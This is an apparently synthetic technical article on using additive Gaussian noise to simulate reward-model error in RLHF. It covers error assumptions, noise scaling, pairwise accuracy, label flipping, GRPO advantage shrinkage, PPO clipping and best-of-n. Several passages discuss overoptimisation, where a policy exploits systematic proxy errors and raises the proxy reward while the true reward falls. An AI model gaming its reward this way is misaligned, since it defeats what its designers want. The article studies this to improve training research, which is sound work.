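# Additive Gaussian reward noise as a simulation of reward-model error in policy optimisation

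## What is added reward noise meant to stand in for?

Additive Gaussian reward noise is random error from a normal distribution that researchers add to a reward they trust to imitate an unreliable one. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each one (the reward) and shifts towards whatever scored well, so a wrong score shifts it towards the wrong things. People who train language models this way nearly always have a score that is wrong to some degree. Adding noise to a good score is an easy way to study the harm such errors do, but the results are useful only to the extent that the noise resembles the mistakes of real rewards.

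### Policies, reward models and two rewards

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Its policy is the rule for switching the heater on or off given the temperature reading. A language model is itself a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. An episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the model usually receives a single reward for the whole response.

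Anyone can write down the thermostat's reward. Nobody can write down "a good answer to this question" as a formula, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to supply the score. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y), and training pushes the number for the preferred response above the number for the rejected one. The usual loss for one comparison is

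log(1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected).

The loss depends only on the difference d, so the comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

The true reward is the score that the designer wants the policy to maximise. The proxy reward is the imperfect score that the policy is trained on. A learned reward model is the obvious example of a proxy, but many systems now train against a verifier, a program or model that marks a response right or wrong with a reward of 1 or 0, and this reward is often a proxy too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are inherently incomplete.

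### Three ways of optimising, and a brake

The simplest way to exploit a reward is best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the original policy's. KL divergence measures the difference as the average, over responses from the new distribution, of log(new probability / old probability). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. That gives about 1.8 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) at n = 16, about 6 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Best-of-n therefore needs many samples and doesn't move far from the original policy.

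Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights. It samples responses, scores them, and computes an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the outcome was than a second network, the value function, predicted at that point. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It clips the objective so that moving a token's probability too far from its old value in a single update does not raise the objective further.

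The value function is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it costly. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped it and introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in their runs) and compares them with one another. Response i gets the group-relative advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. With four responses and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Raise all four rewards by 0.3 and the advantages don't move.

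PPO and GRPO usually run with a KL penalty, so the policy maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the one that training started from. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further away to gain reward. Developers use the penalty because the proxy is imperfect and they have more reason to trust it on responses like those the starting policy writes. In PPO for language models the penalty is usually part of the reward at each token, whereas Shao and colleagues put it directly into the loss. Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up the penalty affected the true reward much as stopping early would. They set it to zero in their other runs, but warned that the result might depend on their settings. Two noise experiments with different values of β are therefore hard to compare, even if the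 noise is identical.

### The error term

Write the proxy as

proxy reward(x, y) = true reward(x, y) + e(x, y).

As it stands this is bookkeeping. The reward error e is by definition whatever is left after subtracting the true reward from the proxy, so every proxy fits the equation, however bad. The content comes from what one assumes about e. The Gaussian assumption in full is that e follows a normal distribution and that:

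- its mean is zero, so the proxy is neither generous nor harsh on average;
- its variance σ² is constant, the same for a short reply as for a long one and for an easy prompt as for a hard one;
- it is independent of the response, so nothing in the text helps to predict it;
- it is independent of the other errors, so the mistake on one response carries no information about the mistake on the next;
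- it is independent of the true reward, so the proxy misjudges good and bad responses equally often and by equal amounts.

The noise's standard deviation, σ, doesn't determine what happens when the same response is scored twice. With fresh noise, the experimenter draws a new error each time, so a response that scores too high once may score too low the next time. With frozen noise, the experimenter draws one error per response and reuses it, so a response that scores too high once will do so every time. The two can therefore be quite different rewards to optimise against, even with the same σ.

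Gao and colleagues model the proxy as the true reward plus independent noise, and call this the simplest toy example of how optimising a proxy falls short. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use the same equation, with a normal true reward and normal noise, to derive how a reward model's accuracy should relate to the shortfall. Neither group claims that all real errors take this form.

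The word "Gaussian" describes a shape but doesn't specify how reward errors depend on one another or on the action. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) also models the observed reward as a Gaussian perturbation of the true one, but with a full covariance matrix Σ, which allows errors on different responses to be correlated. It gives as reasons that a Gaussian captures means and covariances, keeps the calculations tractable, and approximates any distribution with light enough tails. Independent noise of constant variance is the special case in which Σ has σ² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two reward perturbations with "Gaussian" in their names. One is noise drawn afresh at each query, and the other is a deterministic bell-shaped bump over one region of the actions that stays the same across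 queries.

### Four things people mean by "correlated"

Noise experiments are usually criticised because real reward errors are correlated. "Correlated" can mean at least four things here, each with different consequences. A teacher marking exam essays can illustrate them, with the mark an essay deserves as the true reward.

A reward model's errors can be correlated across responses that share a feature, just as a teacher who likes neat handwriting might give every neat essay two marks too many. Such errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on a property of the prompt or the response. A systematic error is exploitable if it raises the response's reward and the policy can learn to produce the property that triggers it, as students can practise their handwriting once they learn of the teacher's preference.

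Errors can also be correlated across responses to one prompt, as when a lenient marking scheme gives every student who answers question 3 an extra mark. If the error is the same for every response, it is a prompt-level offset, which distorts comparisons between prompts but not the ranking of responses to the same prompt. Pairwise comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot detect it, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean.

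Errors can also be correlated across reward models. Two models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, so checking one model's score against the other's may not reveal an error. Averaging the scores of several models helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Finally, the error can be correlated with the true reward. A teacher who dislikes extreme marks grades brilliant essays too low and dreadful ones too high. Binary verifiers also make errors that depend on the true reward. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. On correct answers its error is either 0 or −1, and averages −0.10. On wrong answers it is either 0 or +1, and averages +0.05. These averages can be equal only if both are zero, so any binary verifier that makes mistakes violates the Gaussian assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. For this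 reason *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, follows earlier work in calling an error random when it is independent of the prompt and the response *given* the true reward, which is a weaker condition than full independence.

These four can occur in any combination. The teacher who favours neat handwriting may well have trained beside a colleague who favours it too, and neat students may also write better essays.

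### Why simulate at all?

Researchers use simulations because the true reward is rarely available. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the learned reward as a surrogate for an unknown utility, so the error can't be calculated by subtracting one from the other. Asking people is possible but expensive. Gao and colleagues needed a great many measurements of small effects, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could query the gold model at any time, so they could track its score as a stand-in for the true reward while the policy optimised the proxy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also simulates human preferences with a high-quality reward model. *InfoRM* (2024)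 explains that overoptimisation, in which continued optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls, can be observed in the simulated set-up but not in real-world settings.

Gao and colleagues use a gold model in place of a person. They acknowledge that this set-up misses any gap between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over. Still, the proxy in such an experiment is a learned model, so its errors are those of a learned model. The experimenter can make those errors larger or smaller by changing the proxy's size or its training data, but can't choose what form they take.

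Adding noise to a trusted reward lets the experimenter choose the size of the error, σ, without training a reward model. The experimenter can run the same training at σ = 0, 0.1 and 0.5 with everything else fixed, and still knows the true reward exactly. This control explains the method's appeal better than any belief that reward models err at random. However, results from such experiments can be interpreted too broadly. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the rewards in training, finds that its method degrades slowly under moderate noise, and interprets this as robustness to "imperfect reward annotations". That conclusion covers imperfect annotations in general, although the experiment tested only one kind of imperfection.

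(Some people add Gaussian noise to rewards without simulating anything. *ReDit* (2025) does it to help training along when the original reward takes only a few discrete values. Such work bears on what noise does, but makes no claim that the noise resembles a reward model's mistakes.)

### Adequate for what?

A wind tunnel can be good for measuring drag and useless for measuring noise in the cabin. "Is Gaussian noise an adequate simulation?" has the same problem until one names the quantity to predict. There are four that people seem to want:

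1. The speed of learning: how many updates the policy needs to reach a given true reward.
2. The final true reward: where the policy ends up.
3. The onset of overoptimisation: whether the true reward ever turns downwards, and at what KL divergence or training step it does so.
4. The ranking of competing methods: if method A beats method B under added noise, whether A also beats B under a real imperfect reward.

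Tests 1 and 2 are easy to confuse when training stops after a fixed number of steps, because a policy that is only learning more slowly looks the same as one that has settled at a lower reward. Only a longer run can distinguish them. Test 2 also needs a common scale, since different experiments measure reward in different units. Wen and colleagues divide the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the true reward directly with the same settings. A value of 1 means that the errors did not reduce the gain, and a negative value means that the policy ended up worse than it started.

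Test 3 covers the shape of the whole true-reward curve. A simulation might get the true reward right at step 200 but miss its collapse by step 400, and the collapse is what matters for deciding when to stop training.

In the first three tests, σ is a free parameter, so an experimenter who tunes it after seeing the results can often fit a single number such as the final reward. To make a prediction rather than a fit, the experimenter has to set σ beforehand from the size of the reward model's errors, for instance so that the noisy reward ranks pairs of responses as accurately as the reward model does, and then check whether the training outcomes agree.

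Test 4 is less demanding, because a simulation can get all the magnitudes wrong and still pass if it ranks the methods correctly. It also matters most in practice, since showing that a new algorithm holds up under added noise encourages readers to use it with a real reward model. A simulation could fail the other three tests and pass this one if its distortions affected every method about equally. But they might not, because a method that copes with noise by averaging over many samples has an advantage when errors are independent, but not when every sample has the same error.

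## How do experiments add noise to a reward?

Adding Gaussian noise takes one line of code, which replaces the reward r with r + ε, where ε is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The experimenter must also decide when to draw ε, what scale to measure σ on, and whether to add the noise to the reward itself or to the human judgements used to train the reward model. Two papers with the same σ can differ on all of these choices, and some papers don't report them.

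### When to draw the noise

The simplest method adds new random noise each time it scores a response. This assumes a judge who is right on average but inconsistent. Averaging k scores for the same response reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/√k.

Frozen noise takes more work to implement because the program has to store the draw for every response or compute it from the text. Scoring the same response again gives the same error, so it adds no information. Learned reward models are closer to this kind of noise, since they normally give the same input the same score. If a language model samples a written judgement before giving a mark, its error also has a part that varies between samples. Oddly, though, frozen noise gives unrelated errors to two responses that differ only by a comma.

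The choice between fixed and redrawn noise matters only if training scores the same response more than once. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so a run that scores each response once and discards it behaves the same either way. Short answers do repeat, and so do the responses in a fixed data set if training passes over it several times. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* trains on a fixed data set and doesn't specify whether it redraws the noise on each pass. If it does, averaging over four passes halves the standard deviation of the noise on each reward.

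In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) add noise to the reward while a language model is writing. One of the decoding methods they study takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores the response so far with each of them appended, and keeps the token with the best combination of probability and reward. They propose first passing the reward through an S-shaped curve, which separates responses above a threshold from those below it and flattens the differences elsewhere. They also guide the decoding with the score plus N(0, 1) noise, because real reward models contain noise, and then judge the finished response by the score without it.

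With noise added, the plain method's average score fell from 3.23 to 3.14 in one setting and rose from 3.26 to 3.31 in another. With the S-shaped curve, the average fell from 3.33 to 3.31 in the first setting and stayed at 3.40 in the second, which Wang and colleagues interpret as strong robustness. They don't state whether the noise is fresh or frozen, but the difference hardly matters here because the decoder scores each candidate text once.

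More importantly, the description of the test gives σ = 1 but not the spread of scores among the ten candidates. If those scores typically differ by 5, noise of this size rarely changes which token scores highest and the test is easy, but if they differ by 0.2, the noise largely determines the choice. The "clean" score also comes from a learned reward model, so the noise is added to any errors that model already makes.

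### Noise relative to what?

The standard deviation σ of the noise is in the same units as the reward, so σ = 0.5 is large for a verifier that gives 0 or 1 but small for ratings from 0 to 10.

Some experimenters therefore set σ relative to the scale. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) normalises its simulated measurements before adding noise, so its 5% sensing noise means 5% of the full scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a chosen noise level by the range of the rewards. The range is easy to compute, but it depends only on the highest and lowest rewards. If rewards otherwise run from 0 to 10, a single outlier of 100 makes the noise ten times larger for every response. The standard deviation of the rewards is less sensitive to outliers.

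Using one σ for the whole data set also gives prompts with closely matched responses relatively more noise than prompts with very different responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) avoids this in its theoretical model by giving each prompt its own noise and its own gap between good and bad responses. The ratio of the gap to the noise then determines how accurately the reward separates good responses from bad ones.

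Many training methods normalise rewards, and noise with the same σ has a different effect depending on whether it is added before or after that step. For example, if GRPO samples a large group of responses and half are correct, the noise-free rewards of 1 and 0 become advantages of +1 and −1.

- With σ = 0.5 *after* normalisation, right and wrong responses are 2 apart and the noise is a quarter of that gap.
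- With σ = 0.5 *before* normalisation, they are 1 apart and the noise is half the gap. Normalisation then divides everything by about 0.71, the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which leaves a gap of about 1.4 instead of 2.

The difference is clearer when every response in the group is correct, so that the clean advantages are all zero. Noise added to the advantages then has size σ. If the noise is added to the rewards instead, it is the only variation in the group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales it to size 1, whether σ was 0.5 or 0.001.

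### From noise level to pairwise accuracy

A more useful description of the noise is how often it puts two responses in the wrong order. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each score gives the difference between the scores a standard deviation of √2·σ, as *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* also notes. If the true rewards differ by Δ, the noise therefore reverses the order with probability Φ(−Δ/(√2·σ)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

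A single figure for a whole set of responses also depends on how the gaps vary. The derivation below assumes that the true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and both are independent across responses. Let s = σ/τ.

1. The true gap between two random responses is Gaussian with standard deviation √2·τ, and the gap between their errors is Gaussian with standard deviation √2·σ.
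2. Divide both by √2·τ. The true gap becomes X and the proxy gap becomes X + sY, where X and Y are independent standard normals.
3. The proxy orders the pair correctly if X and X + sY have the same sign. By symmetry it is enough to consider X > 0.
4. Plot (X, Y) as a point in the plane. Its direction is uniformly distributed, because two independent standard normals have no preferred direction. With X > 0, the angle lies anywhere between −π/2 and π/2.
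5. The condition X + sY > 0 means Y/X > −1/s, so the angle must exceed −arctan(1/s). The favourable angles span π/2 + arctan(1/s) out of a total of π.

Hence

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(1/s)/π.

This gives about 85% at s = 0.5, 75% at s = 1 and 65% at s = 2. Accuracy falls slowly as the noise grows, and noise with three times the spread of the true reward still leaves about 60% of pairs in the right order. To simulate a reward model of accuracy P, an experimenter can invert the formula and set s = 1/tan(π(P − 1/2)), which is about 1.4 for a model that is right on 70% of pairs.

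The Reward Partitioning experiment uses responses rated from 0 to 10. It standardises the ratings across the training set to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adds noise with σ = 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model to a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
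|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 81.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 85.8 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 80.4 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 86.2 | 89.5 | 86.3 | 82.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.6 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1 | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 84.0 |

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* calls the effect of σ = 0.1 a marginal degradation. That fits its automatic measures of text similarity, but the win rates rose for all six models, and did so again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. A little noise may help this method, or the clean and noisy runs may differ in some other way. Either way, it is hard to conclude much from the changes at σ = 0.5, which are all smaller than 2 points. The drop of 4 to 5.5 points at σ = 1.0 is clearer.

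How much σ = 1.0 degrades the reward depends on whether the noise is added before or after standardisation, which the paper doesn't specify. If it is added afterwards, s = 1 and the reward orders about 75% of pairs correctly, treating the ratings as roughly Gaussian. If it is added beforehand, and the raw ratings have a standard deviation of, say, 2 points, s = 0.5 and the figure is 85%. Both figures are for pairs from anywhere in the data set, but training depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, whose ratings vary less. If half the variance of the ratings lies between prompts, the reward orders about 70% of same-prompt pairs correctly when noise is added after standardisation.

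So the setting that the paper calls strong corruption could mean anything from 70% to 85% accuracy, which may be no worse than an ordinary reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained proxy reward models that reached 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

Test accuracy can give the wrong noise level, because the conversion requires accuracy against the true reward and the test labels can be wrong. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, a reward model that orders every pair correctly scores only 75% on the test, and one that scores 70% orders 90% of pairs correctly. The noise level that matches 90% accuracy is s ≈ 0.3, but an experimenter who treated 70% as the true accuracy would use s ≈ 1.4, more than four times as much noise.

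### Noise on ratings and preference labels

Experiments can also add noise one stage earlier, to the judgements used to train the reward model. This noise affects the policy only through the reward model, which averages over many noisy judgements as it fits them and turns the remaining noise into a fixed function of the response.

Metz and colleagues built such a simulation for ten control tasks, most of which involved simulated robots learning to move. They generated six kinds of feedback from a known reward, including ratings from 1 to 10 and preferences between two short stretches of behaviour. They then added noise to the feedback, with a standard deviation of β times the range of the rewards (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). For preferences, they added the noise to the underlying rewards and flipped the label whenever the order changed. They trained the reward model on the noisy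 feedback.

The paper draws the noise on the ratings from a truncated Gaussian, but its two descriptions of that noise do not match. The formula in the main text, taken literally, adds a number between 1 and 10 to every rating. The appendix, which surely gives the intended version, centres the Gaussian on the original rating and cuts it off at the ends of the scale, so no noisy rating can fall outside it.

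Because truncation keeps ratings within the scale, a 10 can only fall and a 1 can only rise, so the error no longer has mean zero and depends on the true reward. At β = 0.5, a standard deviation of 5 points, a true 10 becomes 6.6 on average and a true 1 becomes 4.4. The scale also limits how far any rating can move. Metz and colleagues estimate that a truncated Gaussian needs about four times the standard deviation of an untruncated one to perturb the values equally, so their β corresponds to roughly β/4 in an experiment with ordinary Gaussian noise.

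As the noise grew, the learned rewards generally correlated less with the true one, and the correlation fell more for rewards learned from ratings and comparisons than for those learned from descriptions of typical situations. The policies often still performed surprisingly well, although this varied by task, with the swimming robot more sensitive to noise than the hopping one. Moderate noise sometimes even improved the policy. Metz and colleagues suggest that it worked like label smoothing, making the reward model rely on clearly different pairs instead of near-ties.

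Metz and colleagues also warn that their scheme may understate human error. Gaussian noise on the rewards mostly flips preferences between options with nearly equal rewards, but people also misclick or misunderstand the task, and those mistakes can be as likely on an obvious comparison as on a close one. The usual alternative is to flip a fixed share of labels regardless of the gap in reward. Metz and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues (2017), who flipped 10%.

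Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of preference labels to imitate human annotators, who typically agree with one another on 60 to 75% of comparisons. The rate is reasonable, since two annotators who each err independently on a quarter of pairs agree 62.5% of the time. Gaussian noise with s = 1 also puts a quarter of pairs in the wrong order, but its errors fall mostly on pairs with similar true rewards. Random flipping reverses 25% of pairs whatever the gap between their true rewards. By the formula for a known gap, Gaussian noise reverses 36% of pairs whose true rewards are half a standard deviation apart and under 2% of pairs three standard deviations apart.

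With enough data, a reward model can still rank two responses correctly when some of the preference labels are randomly flipped. If it is trained on many labels for the same comparison and a quarter of them are flipped, the preferred response still wins 75% of the time, and the usual loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.75/0.25), about 1.1. The preferred response still scores higher, but by less than it would with clean labels. With limited data, the reward model also fits some of the flips and generalises from them to similar responses, so independent mistakes in the labels can become systematic errors in the reward.

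The results are consistent with this. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels and used their average score for best-of-n. They saw no overoptimisation with clean labels, but they did when 25% of the labels were flipped. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) used PPO to train a policy against a 3-billion-parameter reward model. With clean preferences, the gold score kept improving. With noisy preferences, it declined late in training and the policy moved further from its starting point. Label noise thus makes the reward model worse, and results obtained with it do not carry over to noise added directly to a reward.

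### Right-or-wrong rewards

A verifier that gives only 1 or 0 can't make a Gaussian error. Adding Gaussian noise to its output produces rewards it could never give, such as 0.83 or −0.4, and gives different rewards to two correct answers to the same prompt. *ReDit* adds such noise to speed up training, and notes that it also makes an originally perfect reward less accurate. An experimenter who wants to imitate the verifier's mistakes would instead flip the reward with some probability p.

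Gaussian noise leaves the expected reward of every response unchanged, but flipping a binary reward with probability p does not. A correct answer then has an expected reward of 1 − p and a wrong one has an expected reward of p, so the expected gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2p. If correct answers are rejected and wrong ones accepted at different rates, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two rates. A program that compares the final answer with a stored one returns the same verdict each time it checks the same answer, so flips that imitate it should be frozen rather than redrawn.

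Flips and Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation can differ in how often they preserve the order of two answers. Flips with p = 0.1 have a standard deviation of 0.3. For one correct and one wrong answer, they preserve the order 81% of the time, produce a tie 18% of the time and reverse the order 1% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, accuracy is 90%. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 orders the same pair correctly 99% of the time, and its accuracy falls to 90% only at σ ≈ 0.55.

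## What does independent Gaussian noise do to policy optimisation?

Independent Gaussian noise slows policy-gradient training and reduces the gain from best-of-n, but further optimisation does not lower the true reward on average with either method. Short calculations show why, and which of the Gaussian assumptions the result depends on.

### Noise in the policy gradient

PPO and GRPO build on REINFORCE, an algorithm that samples a response y and changes the policy's parameters by the reward times ∇log π(y|x). This vector, called the score function, is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Averaged over responses, the change points along the gradient of the expected reward. With a proxy reward, the average becomes

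E[proxy reward · ∇log π] = E[true reward · ∇log π] + E[e · ∇log π].

The gradient under the proxy is therefore the true gradient plus the expected product of the error and the score function. The score function averages to zero over the policy's own responses because their probabilities sum to 1, so an error changes the average update only if it is correlated with the score function.

In a simple example, a policy has one parameter, the log-odds of writing response A rather than B, and starts with a 50% probability of writing each. The score function is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the correct reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the true gradient is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, which moves the policy towards A.

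- If the proxy always gives B 2 points too many, the error contributes 0.5 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The total is −0.25, and the policy moves towards B.
- If the proxy gives both responses 2 points too many, the contributions are +0.5 and −0.5, and they cancel. This is a prompt-level offset.
- If the error on B is +2 half the time and −2 the other half, the contributions average to zero. A single update may still go the wrong way.

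Fresh Gaussian noise behaves like the error in the last case. For this to hold, the errors must average to zero for each response, but they need not be normally distributed, and their variance can differ between responses.

What fresh noise does add is variance. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analyse policies that learn from simulated episodes scored by a learned reward model. They prove that independent zero-mean reward noise leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average. With K episodes of H steps, the noise adds at most

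σ²·H·W² / (K·(1 − γ)²)

to the variance of the estimate, where γ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less, and W² is the expected value of the largest squared length of ∇log π in an episode. Their experiments concern other results in the paper, so this one rests on the proof alone. For a language model that gets one reward per response, H is 1 and γ drops out, which leaves σ²W²/K.

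If the method subtracts the mean reward, and the size of ∇log π is unrelated to the reward, the variance of the gradient estimate without noise is roughly proportional to τ²/K, where τ is the standard deviation of the true reward among responses to one prompt. With noise, it is roughly proportional to (τ² + σ²)/K. To estimate the gradient as precisely as without noise, the experimenter therefore needs roughly 1 + s² times as many responses, where s = σ/τ. That means twice as many at s = 1 and five times as many at s = 2.

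### More ratings or better ones?

If noise only adds variance, an experimenter can compensate by sampling more responses or paying for more accurate ratings. Timor and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed budget between the two. If the ratings for an episode cost c and have noise variance σ²(c), the number of episodes is proportional to 1/c, and the bound on the added variance is proportional to c·σ²(c). The best c minimises this product.

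According to the bound, the most accurate ratings available are the best choice if doubling the cost of a rating cuts the noise variance by more than half, and the cheapest ratings with more episodes are better if it cuts the variance by less than half. Averaging independent annotators falls exactly on the boundary, since two annotators cost twice as much and halve the variance. The bound is then the same for either choice, but more episodes also reduce the variance that exists without the noise, so one annotator per response is better when responses are cheap to generate.

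Neither remedy works on a systematic error. Timor and colleagues show that, when the error is systematic, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is a variance divided by K plus a term that does not depend on K. In the example above, where the proxy always overrates B, a larger sample only makes the policy move towards B more reliably.

### Shrinkage in GRPO

Noise enlarges the group standard deviation by which GRPO divides each advantage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives the enlarged denominator, and the size of the effect follows from it in three steps:

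1. Write each reward as rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ, with true reward fᵢ and noise εᵢ. In a large group the variance of the rewards is about τ² + σ².
2. The advantage is then about (fᵢ − mean(f) + εᵢ)/√(τ² + σ²), because the noise nearly cancels in the group mean.
3. Averaging over the noise leaves (fᵢ − mean(f))/√(τ² + σ²), which is the noise-free advantage multiplied by 1/√(1 + s²).

The factor is 0.89 at s = 0.5, 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.45 at s = 2, so GRPO still pushes the policy in the right direction on average, but less strongly.

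This calculation treats the denominator as a constant, although the noise affects it as well as the numerator. *REINFORCE++* (2025) proves that for Gaussian rewards the normalised advantage is a biased estimate at any finite group size, even without added noise. The approximation is good in large groups. A formula in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) implies that the group's standard deviation is on average about 4% below the true one with 8 Gaussian rewards and 0.4% below it with 64.

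Groups of two responses behave differently from larger groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The better response gets an advantage of +1, or −1 if the noise reverses the order. On average, a pair whose true rewards differ by 3σ keeps 97% of its advantage, and a pair whose true rewards differ by 0.5σ keeps 28%. If the true rewards are Gaussian, the average product of advantage and true reward still shrinks by a factor of exactly 1/√(1 + s²), whatever the group size.

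Noise of constant σ also affects some prompts far more than others, because τ differs between prompts. With σ = 0.5 and a verifier's rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt that the policy gets right half the time keeps about 71% of its signal, as in the earlier normalisation example. If the policy gets a prompt right 99% of the time, τ is 0.1, the signal shrinks to 20%, and noise makes up 96% of the variance of the advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies language-model agent training, likewise proves a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate that rises as a prompt's reward variance falls.

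Noise can therefore change which prompts GRPO concentrates on. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) shows that with binary rewards GRPO weights a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct responses, and criticises GRPO for giving too much weight to prompts that the policy has nearly solved. Without noise, a prompt with p = 0.99 gets five times the weight of one with p = 0.5. With noise of σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/√(p(1 − p) + σ²) and the ratio drops to 1.4. If a little noise improves a GRPO run, this change in weights is one possible reason, and it is unrelated to how well GRPO tolerates a poor reward.

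Dropping the division avoids magnifying small, noisy differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model. Win rates rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. In mathematics, where the rewards were binary and noise-free, the division made little difference. These results fit the noise explanation but do not establish it, because dropping the division also changes the weights of the prompts, and nobody measured whether the reward model's errors were independent.

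Dropping the division does not restore the speed of learning either. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size, so a shrinkage to 0.71 resembles a 29% lower learning rate. But most language-model training uses the Adam optimiser, which also divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If sampling variance dominates those gradients, noise increases their size by a factor of about √(1 + s²) without the division, and Adam shrinks the update by the same factor. Raising the learning rate would compensate, but it would also enlarge the random part of each update.

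### Why clipping breaks the simple argument

Zero-mean noise averages out of the gradient when the update is linear in the reward, meaning that it multiplies each reward by a factor that doesn't depend on the noise. Clipping in PPO and GRPO violates this condition. These methods often make several updates from one batch of responses, and clipping depends on the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the response. A token stops contributing to the gradient if its advantage is positive and the ratio is above a limit such as 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and the ratio is below about 0.8. Noise can change the sign of the advantage and therefore whether the token contributes.

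At the first update every ratio is 1, and Hernandez and colleagues note that clipping has no first-order effect there. But that update already uses the noise, so a response with a high noise draw becomes more probable and its tokens reach the upper clipping limit sooner. At the next update, the noise affects both the advantage and whether a token still contributes to the gradient, and the average of their product need not be zero.

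Simply removing the clipping may not be practical. In experiments in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), plain REINFORCE collapsed, while versions with clipping performed almost the same as GRPO.

An extreme test is to train on pure noise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses a report that Qwen-Math models improved strikingly on the MATH500 benchmark after training on random rewards, although by the simple argument the policy should not improve on average. One explanation is that clipping favours tokens that are already likely. With a limit of 1.2, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it stops contributing, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards would then make the model's likely outputs even more likely, and in these models those outputs may happen to be good. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes the published findings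 as conflicting and examines whether clipping provides a learning signal at all.

The theory of noise is therefore weaker for GRPO than for REINFORCE. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) called the interaction between reward noise and group-based optimisation underexplored, and experiments are needed to determine how much random reward flipping GRPO tolerates.

### Best-of-n and regressional Goodhart

Best-of-n selects the response with the highest proxy reward and has no gradient in which noise could average out. A response can win because it is good or because noise raised its score. Usually both are true of the winner, so its true reward tends to be lower than its proxy reward. This shortfall is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

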